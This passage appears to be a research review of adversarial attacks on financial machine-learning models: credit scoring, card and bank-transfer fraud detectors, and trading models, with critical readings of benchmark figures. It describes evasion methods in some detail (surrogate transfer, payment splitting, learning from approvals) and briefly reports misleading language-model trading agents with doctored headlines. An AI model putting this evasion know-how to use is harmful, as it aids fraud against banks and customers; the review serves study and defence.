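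In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues also limited the total size of the changes, to an L2 distance of 0.5. Their Constrained Adaptive Attack runs the gradient attacks first, then uses a slower evolutionary search on the applications for which those attacks fail. They defined ten relations between features that a valid Lending Club application must satisfy, seven of them non-linear. They attacked only applications that the model rightly rejected, and counted any invalid record as a failed attack. The rules gave the models very little protection. TabTransformer rejected 70.6 per cent of all the applications that deserved rejection before the attack and 13.5 per cent after it. For two other networks, RLN and VIME, the share fell from 68.1 to 0.1 per cent and from 66.6 to 6.6 per cent.

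The same attack did much less damage to some models that detect botnet traffic, where the data obey 360 linear rules. TabTransformer stayed at 95.3 per cent, but VIME fell from 95.1 to 40.8 per cent. Both networks faced the same rules and the same attack, so a long list of rules does not guarantee robustness either.

### Enforcing the rules during the attack

FraudBench measures how much the treatment of the rules affects the result. Zeng and colleagues keep the trained model, the test records and the budget fixed, and change only the protocol. For the white-box tests the model is a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack is CAPGD, the adaptive version of projected gradient descent that Simonetto and colleagues developed. It takes ten steps and may move each processed column by up to 0.1. There are three protocols, the last with two variants:

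- Unconstrained (A): the attack may change any column, and nothing checks the result.
- Filtered afterwards (B): the attack is the same, but the tester discards every altered record that breaks a rule.
- Enforced during the attack (C1): after each step, the program repairs the record. On the Lending Club data it recalculates the instalment from the current amount, rate and term. On card data it sets the largest column of each category to 1 and the rest to 0.
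- Enforced, with a mutability mask (C2): the program also multiplies each step by a list of ones and zeros, so that columns outside the attacker's control do not move.

The four datasets in the benchmark are CCFD (real card payments), IEEE-CIS (online payments), Sparkov (simulated card payments) and Lending Club. CCFD acts as a control because its features are anonymised, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them. In the table, a feasible flip is a record whose predicted class changed and that satisfies every rule in the program. All figures are averages over three runs.

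| Dataset | PR-AUC before attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | Feasible flips, filtered | Feasible flips, enforced | Feasible flips, enforced with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.0 | not run | not run |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The jump from 3.7 to 2,071.0 occurs because an attack that ignores the instalment formula changes the amount, the rate and the instalment separately, and the three almost never agree afterwards. Following the formula barely restricts the attacker, because it fixes one column and leaves dozens of others free. A bank that only filtered out invalid records would get a reassuring PR-AUC of 0.306, against 0.308 before the attack. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since it mainly reflects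 how bad the attack was at producing valid records.

On the Lending Club data, the mask raises the number of feasible flips even though it gives the attacker fewer options. Without the mask, 73.2 per cent of the flips were feasible, which implies about 2,829 flips in all. With the mask there were 2,832, all of them feasible. The mask therefore hardly changed how often the attack worked, but it stopped the attack from producing infeasible records. For example, recalculating the instalment doesn't fix a record with more open accounts than total accounts, but the attack can't create that error when the mask freezes both of those bureau entries.

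On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut the number of flips from about 198, slightly under half of them feasible, to 4.3. The PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its value before the attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the model relies on features an attacker can change. In their account, the Lending Club model relies heavily on fields the borrower can change, while the IEEE-CIS model relies on fields the payment company controls. They call the IEEE-CIS mask conservative, so a fraudster with more control than they assumed might do better.

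### How far to trust the Lending Club figures

The Lending Club model was weak even before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308 compared with about 0.20 for random ranking. Many good and bad borrowers must have had similar scores, and when scores are crowded around the threshold, a small input change can move a borrower across it. The 2,832 flips may therefore reflect this network's weakness as much as any general vulnerability of credit models.

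The PR-AUC of 0.105 under attack is worse than random ranking because the attack almost completely reverses the ranking. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the attack uses a test record's true label to push the score the wrong way, so a defaulter's risk score goes down and a good borrower's would go up. When a fifth of the cases are positive, ranking every defaulter below every good borrower would give a PR-AUC of about 0.11, which is roughly the minimum. No lender would face applicants who all behaved this way, because most don't attack the model and good borrowers don't want to look worse. The PR-AUC is also 0.105 under both variants with enforced rules, and since it can hardly fall further, we can't use it to tell whether the mask weakened the attack.

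The flip count has a similar problem because it includes any change of prediction. It does not separate risky borrowers whom the model newly approves from good borrowers whom it newly declines, and only the new approvals of risky borrowers are evasion. FraudBench uses a tenth of each dataset and keeps a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about 26,800 loans, some 5,400 of them defaults. The 2,832 flips are therefore 10.6 per cent of all the test loans, or at most 53 per cent of the defaults. Ghamizi et al. and Simonetto et al. avoid this ambiguity by starting only from applications that the model was right to refuse. The CCFD control is weak evidence because the same sampling, at a fraud rate of 0.17 per cent, leaves only about ten frauds in its test set.

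It is also unclear whether the mask freezes the interest rate, which the repair step uses to recalculate the instalment. Zeng and colleagues freeze credit-bureau records and the platform's internal features, and they give loan amount, income, purpose and term as examples of what a borrower may influence, but they do not list the mask field by field. The lender sets the rate, largely according to how risky it thinks the loan is. If the attack can lower the rate, it can make an application look like one the lender had already judged to be safer, which no applicant can do. Anyone relying on the figure of 2,832 should first rerun the test with the rate frozen.

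Categories cause the opposite problem. Under a budget of 0.1, the column for the chosen category can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and any other column in the group can rise only from 0 to 0.1. The repair step on the card data sets the largest column to 1, so it always restores the original category. The test therefore can't find a flip that depends on a different category, even though a thief can choose another type of merchant. The Lending Club repair deals only with the instalment. Zeng and colleagues mention one-hot validity among that dataset's rules for the term of the loan, but not for its purpose. If the program doesn't check the purpose, some of the flips counted as feasible may be loans with a fractional purpose.

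The budget also doesn't measure what a change would cost. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a later version of the paper by Simonetto and colleagues, credits Kireev and co-workers with suggesting that a test should weigh the cost of changing each feature against the benefit. It also notes that researchers have proposed several measures of how noticeable a change to a table is, but that nobody had compared them with human judgement. A loan officer might well question an altered application even if it passes every coded rule.

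Two preprints from December 2025 add little on which changes an applicant can make. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a credit-scoring network with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and its AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.658. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack kept each feature within a plausible range but did not enforce rules that link features, so some of the altered records may be impossible.

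In the other preprint, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) trained separate models on Lending Club loans from calm and volatile periods. An attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered the AUROC by 0.045 for the calm period and by 0.088 for the volatile one, which is 1.97 times as much. However, both models had an AUROC of 1.0000 before the attack, while the networks of Simonetto and colleagues reached only 0.71 to 0.72 on loans from the same platform. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to how well the sampled features separate the two classes. A more likely explanation is that the features include something the lender learned only after making the loan, such as the amount already repaid. A model with that information is not predicting default, so the ratio of 1.97 would be weak evidence about credit scoring.

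### Changing the entries until the loan passes

In these experiments a program makes the changes, but there is evidence from a large European bank that people do something similar. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers typed in the data, and the bank's system rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected those beyond a cut-off. An officer could not overrule a rejection but could alter the entries and ask for a new rating. Officers earned bonuses for the volume of loans they made, and later defaults did not reduce them.

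Officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application, and they requested the most when the first rating just missed the cut-off. After the bank moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, applications with a first rating of 11, which passed, averaged 1.93 ratings, and those with a first rating of 12 averaged 2.76. Before the change, the jump was between 14 and 15.

In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the system gave a failing rating of 12. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which gave a passing rating of 11. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

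The officers' changes were concentrated in the mutable features. Between the first and last trial, the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts improved significantly more for applications that initially failed than for those that initially passed. The parts based on the credit-bureau score, age and other personal details, and the customer's existing accounts and loans showed no such difference. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers. Berg and colleagues point out that more of an existing customer's rating comes from account activity, which an officer cannot edit. The mask on IEEE-CIS has a similar effect.

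Some of the repeated trials were surely honest corrections, so the researchers checked how often the loans defaulted. Among loans that just passed at a rating of 11 after January 2009, 7.8 per cent of those with one or two trials defaulted within a year, against 10.1 per cent of those with more than two. At the old cut-off of 14, the rates were 7.1 and 12.2 per cent. The first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last rating did not. The new entries had improved the score without a matching improvement in the borrower's chance of repaying, as the definition of evasion requires. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), put the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

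This differs from a computed attack in several ways. The bank's own employees changed the inputs, and they made a handful of attempts by hand, while the genetic algorithm made 200,000. Cutting the customer's debts from €23,000 to €10,000 is a large change, but the employees had little reason to keep changes small. The bank's main systems stored only the last trial, so an ordinary reviewer had no original to compare it with. One risk-management system kept every trial, but the bank's risk managers had rarely used it.

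It is less certain that applicants could find the right changes themselves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a related experiment in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), they built an app that imitated parts of a digital credit application and rewarded participants if it predicted that they were high earners. Participants who could see the decision rule's coefficients tended to change their features in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Those with only opaque access to the rule often failed to move in the right direction. A gradient attack on a linear rule would get every direction right. The participants had no loan at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how well people can work out what a scoring rule rewards than of how many would try it on a real lender.

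## Fraud detection: attacking a model one cannot see

Unlike a loan applicant, who usually applies once under her own name, a card fraudster makes many payments with other people's cards and learns only whether the bank approved or refused each one. He chooses the amount, time and recipient. He cannot directly set the bank's aggregated features, such as spending over the past week, and usually cannot see them, because they also depend on the customer's earlier payments.

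### Every query is a real payment

An attacker may send an image classifier thousands of trial inputs before using the one that works. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a card fraudster can't practise like this. Each trial is an attempted fraud, and a bank that refuses it may also block the card. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) describe how investigators often examine suspicious payments before the bank blocks a card, so a fraudster whose payment is approved can still lose the card later. Banks also keep adapting their models as customers' habits change, so what the fraudster learns goes out of date.

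A fraudster who cannot see the bank's model has to decide how many stolen cards to use to learn which payments it approves. Suppose he has 100 cards, uses each one once, and gets 20 per cent of his payments approved by guessing. If he learns from the first 40 payments a pattern that works 60 per cent of the time, he gets 8 approvals while learning and 36 from the other 60 cards, or 44 in all instead of 20. If he had only 40 cards, he would have none left to use the pattern on. If the bank retrains its model after the fortieth payment and the pattern stops working, he goes back to guessing and gets 20 approvals in all.

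The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* handles this trade-off with reinforcement learning. A program proposes a payment, receives a reward of 1 if the bank approves it and 0 if not, and makes its later proposals more like those that were approved. It needs neither the model's parameters nor the customer's history. Lunghi and colleagues report that it was effective against two detection systems on three datasets.

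Card fraud also gives the attacker some freedom. Investigators see only the few most suspicious payments, so a payment that passes the automatic checks doesn't have to look normal to a person. The attacker also doesn't have to stay close to any particular payment, because he makes up the amount, whereas a loan applicant starts from a real income. A researcher can measure how far an altered payment is from a fraud that the model stopped, but the attacker didn't need that first version. Most laboratory attacks are defined by a limit on how far an input may be changed, and that limit has no obvious counterpart here. The attacker's main constraint is that a smaller payment steals less money.

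### One amount, several inputs

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, model online bank transfers using aggregates that include counts, totals and averages over the past hour, day, week and month, for each customer overall and separately by recipient, country and internet address.

Suppose a customer has made four payments in the past three days: €120, €80 and €40 on earlier days, and €60 this morning. A thief with access to the account wants to take €900. The bank's totals include the payment under review.

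| Input | One payment of €900 | One payment of €400 | Second of two €450 payments, same day | Second of two €450 payments, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €900 | €400 | €450 | €450 |
| Spent in past day | €960 | €460 | €960 | €450 |
| Spent in past week | €1,200 | €700 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Average payment in past week | €240 | €140 | €200 | €200 |

Cutting the amount from €900 to €400 also lowers the daily and weekly totals by €500 each and the average by €100. For a single payment of *a* euros, the daily total is 60 + *a*, the weekly total is 300 + *a*, and the average is (300 + *a*)/5, so the amount determines all four inputs. An attack that treats them as independent might produce a payment of €900 with a weekly total of €700, which would require the customer to have previously spent minus €200. Splitting the payment lowers the amount but not the weekly total, and waiting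 a day lowers only the daily total.

These links narrow the attacker's choices, but they can also magnify the effect of a change. Suppose a linear model adds 0.001 to the fraud logit for each euro of the amount and of each total, and 0.002 for each euro of the average. Cutting the payment by €500 lowers the logit by 0.5 through the amount alone, but by 1.7 through all four inputs together. That would lower a fraud score from 0.62 to 0.23. But the thief has given up more than half the money, and he can't calculate the score in advance unless he knows the customer's history. Even then, some aggregates are hidden from him. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of frauds at a payment terminal over the last few days, which customers and fraudsters generally don't know.

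### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker who can't freely query the bank's model can test payments on a surrogate. If a payment that fools the surrogate also fools the bank's model, the attack has transferred. Attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data tend to draw similar boundaries between fraudulent and honest payments, even when they work differently inside.

Suppose the surrogate and the target are both linear models with 30 inputs and weights of equal size. The attacker moves every input by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the surrogate's score. If the two models' weights have the same sign for 24 inputs and opposite signs for 6, then 24 of the changes lower the target's score and 6 raise it. The target's logit therefore falls 60 per cent as much as the surrogate's (18 units for every 30). If the signs matched for only 15 inputs, the target's logit would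 not change. With 24 matching signs, the attacker has to lower the surrogate's logit by 2.5 to lower the target's by 1.5. He therefore has a reason to go well past the surrogate's decision boundary, which takes larger input changes.

Carminati and colleagues found that standard gradient attacks transferred poorly from a surrogate neural network to a target random forest. They trained both models on the same data, with the same aggregates. Two attacks fooled the neural network with 99.3 and 98.2 per cent of their altered frauds, but in each case only 16.1 per cent fooled the random forest. The conditions favoured the attacks, which could change some inputs by a large proportion of their original value. The attacks also altered the aggregates directly, which only an insider at the bank could do.

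### An attack on bank transfers

For their main experiments, Carminati and colleagues searched over whole payments instead. The attacker picks an amount and considers various times for the transfer. For each time, a program computes the resulting aggregates and passes them to the surrogate. The attacker makes only the transfers that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The recipient is always an account that the customer has never paid before.

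The researchers had about a million real transfers from one banking group, covering 2012–13 and 2014–15. The data contained no known frauds, so they added artificial ones designed with the bank's experts. They trained six detectors on the 2014–15 data up to January 2015 and simulated attacks in the February data. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1 per cent of transfers, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

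Every attacker could make transfers from the victim's account and knew at least a month of its history, for example through malware on the victim's device. Beyond that, the researchers distinguished four levels of knowledge:

- Black-box: older data from the same bank, and a guess at which aggregates the detector uses.
- Black-box with data: the detector's own training data, but not its aggregates or algorithm.
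- Grey-box: the detector's aggregates, but only the older data.
- White-box: everything, so that the surrogate is a copy of the detector.

They also tried three plans for each victim: twenty transfers of €2,500, ten of €10,000, or five of €15,000. The evasion rate is the percentage of transfers made that the detector missed, averaged over victims. The table gives the range across the three plans. Its last column shows how often the detector caught a black-box attacker at least once during the attack on a victim.

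| Detector | Black-box | Black-box with data | Grey-box | Black-box attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 60–63 | 57–59 | 52–65 | 68–93 |
| Neural network | 85–89 | 87–89 | 85–93 | 22–44 |
| XGBoost | 80–87 | 76–83 | 73–93 | 26–69 |
| Logistic regression | 98–100 | 98–100 | 100 | 0–5 |
| Active learning | 54–84 | 45–78 | 64–90 | 36–100 |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 75–95 | 75–94 | not run | 6–26 |

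The paper's abstract gives a range of 60 to 100 per cent, but the full results go as low as 45. Extra knowledge helped attackers little unless it was complete, perhaps because even the black-box attacker had a month of the victim's history and hundreds of thousands of transfers from the same bank. White-box attackers necessarily evaded every detector 100 per cent of the time, because they made only transfers that the detector approved. The share of their planned transfers that they could make is more informative. It was 31 to 39 per cent against the random forest and at least 96 per cent against the logistic regression.

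An evasion rate should also be compared with the share of ordinary frauds that the detector misses. Banksealer caught only 11.5 per cent of the ordinary artificial frauds, and the logistic regression caught 46.2 per cent. Because Banksealer already missed 88 per cent of ordinary frauds, an attack that evades it 75 to 95 per cent of the time makes its performance little worse. The random forest is a better test because it caught 96.2 per cent of ordinary frauds. It caught only about 40 per cent of those that a black-box attacker had chosen with a surrogate. The comparison is rough because the two sets of frauds also differed in other ways, but a gap that wide is good evidence that the method works.

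The evasion rate leaves out the transfers that the surrogate rejected, so it overstates how much an attacker can steal. Under the €2,500 plan, the black-box attacker tried to take €4 million in total and got €0.65 million past the random forest and €2.33 million past the logistic regression. Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals could easily use the method, because banks guard their data closely and the random forest would catch most attackers before they finished. The results also do not show that small changes are enough, because the attack searched for large transfers that happened to be acceptable instead of slightly adjusting a blocked one.

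### From image attacks to a live fraud system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three black-box attacks from image recognition to fraud detection. At the time, the attack software they used treated 0.5 as the score at which a model changes its decision. Fraud models often use a much lower threshold because fraud is rare, so an attack that stopped at 0.45 would still leave the payment blocked.

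Their published test used 1,000 German loan applications, with the 300 rejected ones standing in for frauds. An XGBoost model with a threshold of 0.192 correctly rejected 82 applications in the test set. The unmodified attacks failed on all 82, but every attack succeeded on all of them once the researchers supplied the true threshold. Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and the similar Boundary attack, start from a record that the model already approves, so how much of the change remains at the end matters more than the 100 per cent success rate.

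At first, many altered values were impossible, including 87.0 per cent of those produced by HopSkipJump. Simple corrections, such as rounding values that should be whole numbers, fixed this without reducing the success rate. The researchers also tried to make the changes less noticeable. They assumed that a human reviewer would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields, and gave those fields more weight in the distance that the attack minimises. With the Boundary attack, the number of checked fields altered across all the applications fell from 592 to 214, or from about 7.2 to 2.6 per application. The total rose slightly, to 228, when the attack also had to leave four fields, such as age and credit history, unchanged. No reviewers took part, so we don't know whether a person would have noticed the changes.

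In one case, changing the entry for the applicant's checking account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and flipped the decision. Only one field changed, but the new category may matter a great deal to a lender.

Cartella and colleagues also tested an unnamed fraud system in actual use. They used a surrogate to build 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6 per cent) without human review. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 per cent. The success rate is far below the laboratory figure, but the test is direct evidence that a computed attack can get past a working system whose internals the attacker can't see. However, the researchers had suitable data for training their surrogate, and an outsider would find such data hard to get.

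### Transfer between card-fraud models

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, found much stronger transfer. They used the public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and attacked a logistic regression with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. This cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92 to 56 per cent. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled the logistic regression, 34 (94 per cent) also fooled a random forest.

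Fok and colleagues give the two models' shared training data as one reason for the transfer. The random forest also missed about 5 per cent of frauds before any attack, so it might have missed one or two of the 34 anyway. The size of the change is a bigger reservation. FGSM moved every input by 2.2, and all but two of the inputs are principal components, which mix the original fields, so a fraudster cannot set them one by one. In the example the paper prints, the amount falls only from 19.73 to 17.53, but the component V28 goes from −0.15 to −2.35. Later components normally vary less than earlier ones, so the same shift takes them further outside their usual range.

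The size of the change may also explain why so many more of these attacks transferred than the 16.1 per cent Carminati and colleagues found. Their gradient attack stopped once it had fooled the surrogate by a set margin, whereas FGSM took the full step and could end up far past the decision boundary.

Fok and colleagues report that budgets above 2.2 had no further effect on the logistic regression. This is odd, because a larger change aimed at lowering a linear model's score should always lower it further. Rounding is one possible cause. If the fraud probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the record. In that case, the 56 per cent figure is an overestimate of the model's robustness.

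### Which model looks most robust

The FraudBench results of Zeng and colleagues show how much a bank's choice of model can depend on how the models are tested. On the IEEE-CIS data, where 3.5 per cent of the payments are fraudulent, they ran Square Attack against a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression. They calculated PR-AUC first with no restrictions on the altered records, then with the invalid ones removed. Random ranking would score about 0.035.

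| Model | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, filtered | Decisions changed, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 192.0 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 213.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 109.3 |

The neural network ranks first and XGBoost last in the unconstrained test, and filtering reverses the order. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a model. In the unconstrained test, the neural network lost three quarters of its original PR-AUC of 0.433, and most of the altered records that caused the loss were invalid. Even within this test, the order depends on the measure, because XGBoost ranked payments no better than chance but had the fewest changed decisions.

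As on the loan data, filtering mostly hides the attack's effect. The neural network's filtered score of 0.432 is almost identical to its score on unaltered data. When Zeng and colleagues used a gradient attack that produced no valid records, the filtered score exactly matched the score without an attack, which suggests that the program restores the original record whenever it discards an altered one. XGBoost may simply have been the best detector before the attack.

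On the Lending Club loans, the top-ranked model changes from XGBoost to the ensemble, but the two are only 0.007 apart after filtering. XGBoost stays first on the other two datasets. The choice of attack can matter as much as the treatment of the rules. On the real card payments in CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which in its standard form has no preset budget. Both figures are imprecise because that test set contains very few frauds.

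Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only without rules or with filtering, so FraudBench doesn't show which model would do best against a black-box attacker who follows the rules from the start. To find out, a bank would have to run such an attack on each candidate, allowing changes only to the amount, time, recipient and anything else a fraudster controls, and recomputing the aggregates after each change. It should also limit the number of attempts and return only approvals and refusals, not the scores that Square Attack uses, because no card issuer shows those to a customer.

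### Laboratory attackers and real ones

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies needn't build models to withstand such attacks. Laboratory attackers often know the model and its training data, and someone with that much access to a company usually has easier ways to do harm. They cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks. They also note how few attacks anyone has observed outside research, and found that several of the eight well-known "real-world" cases they reviewed were academic demonstrations with no malicious attacker.

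They back this up with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate, 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, every attack succeeds, and a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the extra cost of training. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to 8.7 points.

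Raff and colleagues name financial institutions among the exceptions to their conclusion, because the potential reward makes attacks a continuous danger. They also rate evasion with little or partial knowledge of the model as a realistic threat. One of their eight cases is a real theft in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. This was evasion for money, but it took much more than a small numerical change to the input.

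The best-documented case of fraudsters adapting to a payment model comes from *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with one of the world's largest online payment companies. It covers the company's transactions from October 2022 to January 2023. Attacks increased sharply after 1 January and doubled the company's loss rate that month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detection system and altered their transactions to exploit them.

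Tan and colleagues also found that these fraudsters pay attention to cost. One of the detector's inputs is the number of days since the company verified an account. A fraudster can wait for an account to age, or buy one about six months old for around $42, compared with $21 for a new one. When account prices rose, more than 60 per cent of the fraudsters stopped buying new accounts for this purpose. Adding half a year to an account's age is a large change to the input, but it costs only about $21 extra. Tan and colleagues therefore place no limit on the size of the changes in their definition of an attack, and assume that the fraudster minimises cost.

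None of this shows that the fraudsters computed perturbations. That would require a surrogate or a copy of the model and a program that searches it for inputs to submit, whereas a fraudster can adapt by trial simply by making payments, seeing which ones go through and doing more of the same. Tan and colleagues allow for gradient methods and language models in their assumptions about attackers, but they don't report how real attackers found the flaws. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues described a brute-force approach in which a fraudster compromises a number of cards and tries payments until he understands what the model accepts. Many fraudsters seem to do less than that. According to *FRAUD-RLA*, most appear to ignore the cardholder's past behaviour when they make their first fraudulent payment with a new card.

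The evidence therefore shows that fraudsters adapt, most plausibly by trial and error, and make whatever changes are easy enough. Researchers produced all the computed attacks on fraud models described here, including the six payments that got past a live system. That doesn't prove criminals never compute attacks, because a bank's records show which payments a fraudster made but not how he chose them. A payment chosen with a surrogate model can look just like a lucky guess.

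## Trading models: altered prices and orders

A trading model's inputs are market prices, volumes and the list of waiting orders. An attacker can alter the copy of this data that one firm receives, which leaves the market unchanged, or place real orders, which change the data everyone sees.

### Who can reach the inputs

An attacker with access to a data feed can change prices without spending money, but getting access is hard. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers three attackers: an intruder who intercepts the data between a broker and one trading program, a dishonest broker, and someone who has broken into an honest broker's systems. The first misleads a single firm, while the other two can mislead all of the broker's customers. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) describes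 the main exchange systems as almost unreachable from outside. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) identifies a weaker spot in the software package that runs the model, where malicious code could alter prices after they arrive.

A firm that buys the same data from several brokers can look for an altered feed by comparing the copies. Nehemya and colleagues warn that this is expensive for an individual trader, and that unaltered feeds also differ because of timing and technical faults.

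Anyone with a brokerage account can place orders, but an attacker needs enough capital to back them, pays fees when they execute, and may lose money if the price then moves against him. He may also face prosecution. Comparing data feeds would not expose him, because his orders really are in the market.

False or doctored news stories can also mislead trading agents built on language models, even when the stories arrive through a genuine feed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), false good news led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. An attacker would still need their own capital and brokerage account to profit from those orders.

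### Two basis points on the price

Nehemya and colleagues tested an altered feed on shares in the S&P 500 index, using minute-by-minute prices and volumes from September 2017 to February 2018. They trained three networks (deep, convolutional and recurrent) to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The software condenses the preceding 25 minutes of data into 17 features for the networks, including the change in average price from one five-minute block to the next and the slope of the price within each block. On test data, the networks predicted the direction correctly 65.6 to 68.3 per cent of the time.

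By the time an attacker had computed a perturbation for the current window, the prices would have changed. The researchers therefore computed one fixed pattern in advance and added it to every later window:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Add the pattern to a batch of past windows and count how often the model predicts a rise.
3. If it does so too rarely, find the smallest extra change that brings the share up to the required level, and add that to the pattern.
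4. If the pattern now exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the limit, then go on to the next batch.

The patterns were built from 120 windows per share, taken from three days in early January 2018, and tested on the following six weeks. Each week's test set had 100 windows that came before a rise and 100 before a fall. The average change was about 0.02 per cent of the price.

For five large companies, the models predicted a rise in more than 92 per cent of cases on average. Random changes of the same size moved that rate by no more than 2 percentage points. A second test covered 15 shares in three price bands.

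| Average share price | Average change | Rises predicted under attack | Predictions changed by the attack | Predictions changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | $0.152 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The rate of 92 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. In every row, subtracting the percentage of changed predictions from the percentage of predicted rises leaves about 50 per cent, so the models must have predicted a rise about half the time before the attack. The attack therefore reversed roughly 79 to 88 per cent of the predicted falls.

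Random noise changed about one prediction in six, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the overall share of predicted rises hardly moved. A prediction that two or three basis points of noise can reverse was close to the decision boundary. The models' modest accuracy also suggests low confidence. If they were calibrated, their average confidence would match their accuracy of about 67 per cent, a logit of only 0.71. Nehemya and colleagues report the direction of the predictions, not their probabilities, so the experiment is good evidence that a tiny change can control a model's output but provides little evidence about confident errors.

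Two basis points is also a larger change in the model's standardised units than it sounds. Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent, or about 6 basis points a minute over a 390-minute trading day if successive moves are independent. The change in average price between neighbouring five-minute blocks then has a standard deviation of about 11 basis points. An attacker who lowers every price in one block by 2 basis points and raises every price in the next by 2 shifts this feature by 4 basis points, or 0.36 standardised units, more than three times the budget of 0.1 for a loan or payment feature in FraudBench.

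On IBM and Apple shares, a pattern computed on one network produced the attacker's intended prediction on the other two in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this transfer to the networks' shared preprocessing code, but the networks also shared training data. A trading firm's private model would probably share neither with the attacker's surrogate, so the result applies mainly to traders who run the same open-source program.

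The attack did worst in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply. It did somewhat better the following week, so the pattern's age can't fully explain the poor result. During the sell-off, a pattern computed in a calm market had to make the models predict a rise from windows of falling prices.

The attack would be harder to carry out on a live feed. The researchers added the pattern to separate windows, but in a live feed each price stays in the window for 25 minutes and moves back one place every minute. A pattern aligned for one prediction is therefore misaligned for the next, unless the attacker can also rewrite prices the program has already received. The study didn't measure trades or profits. It found that simple detectors performed poorly and that retraining on attacked data made the models less accurate on clean data.

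### Orders that change the book

An exchange's order book lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that see only a summary of the book, the size-weighted average (SWA) of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices:

SWA = sum of (price × number of shares) / total number of shares.

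Suppose 1,000 shares are waiting at each of four prices, with buyers at $8.99 and $9.00 and sellers at $9.01 and $9.02. The SWA is $9.005. If an attacker offers another 100 shares for sale at $9.02, the SWA rises by about 0.4 basis points, to about $9.0054. This happens because any order above the average raises it, even though added supply would normally push a price down.

The models receive the SWA every hundredth of a second for one minute, 6,000 values in all. They predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds. To work out how an attacker's orders would alter this input, the researchers wrote a simple simulation on top of historical Nasdaq data:

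1. The attacker adds a whole number of shares at one of the listed prices.
2. The simulation carries the order forward into later snapshots at the same dollar price, even if that price is no longer, say, the third best.
3. As soon as any trade takes place at that price, the simulation treats the attacker's order as filled and removes it.
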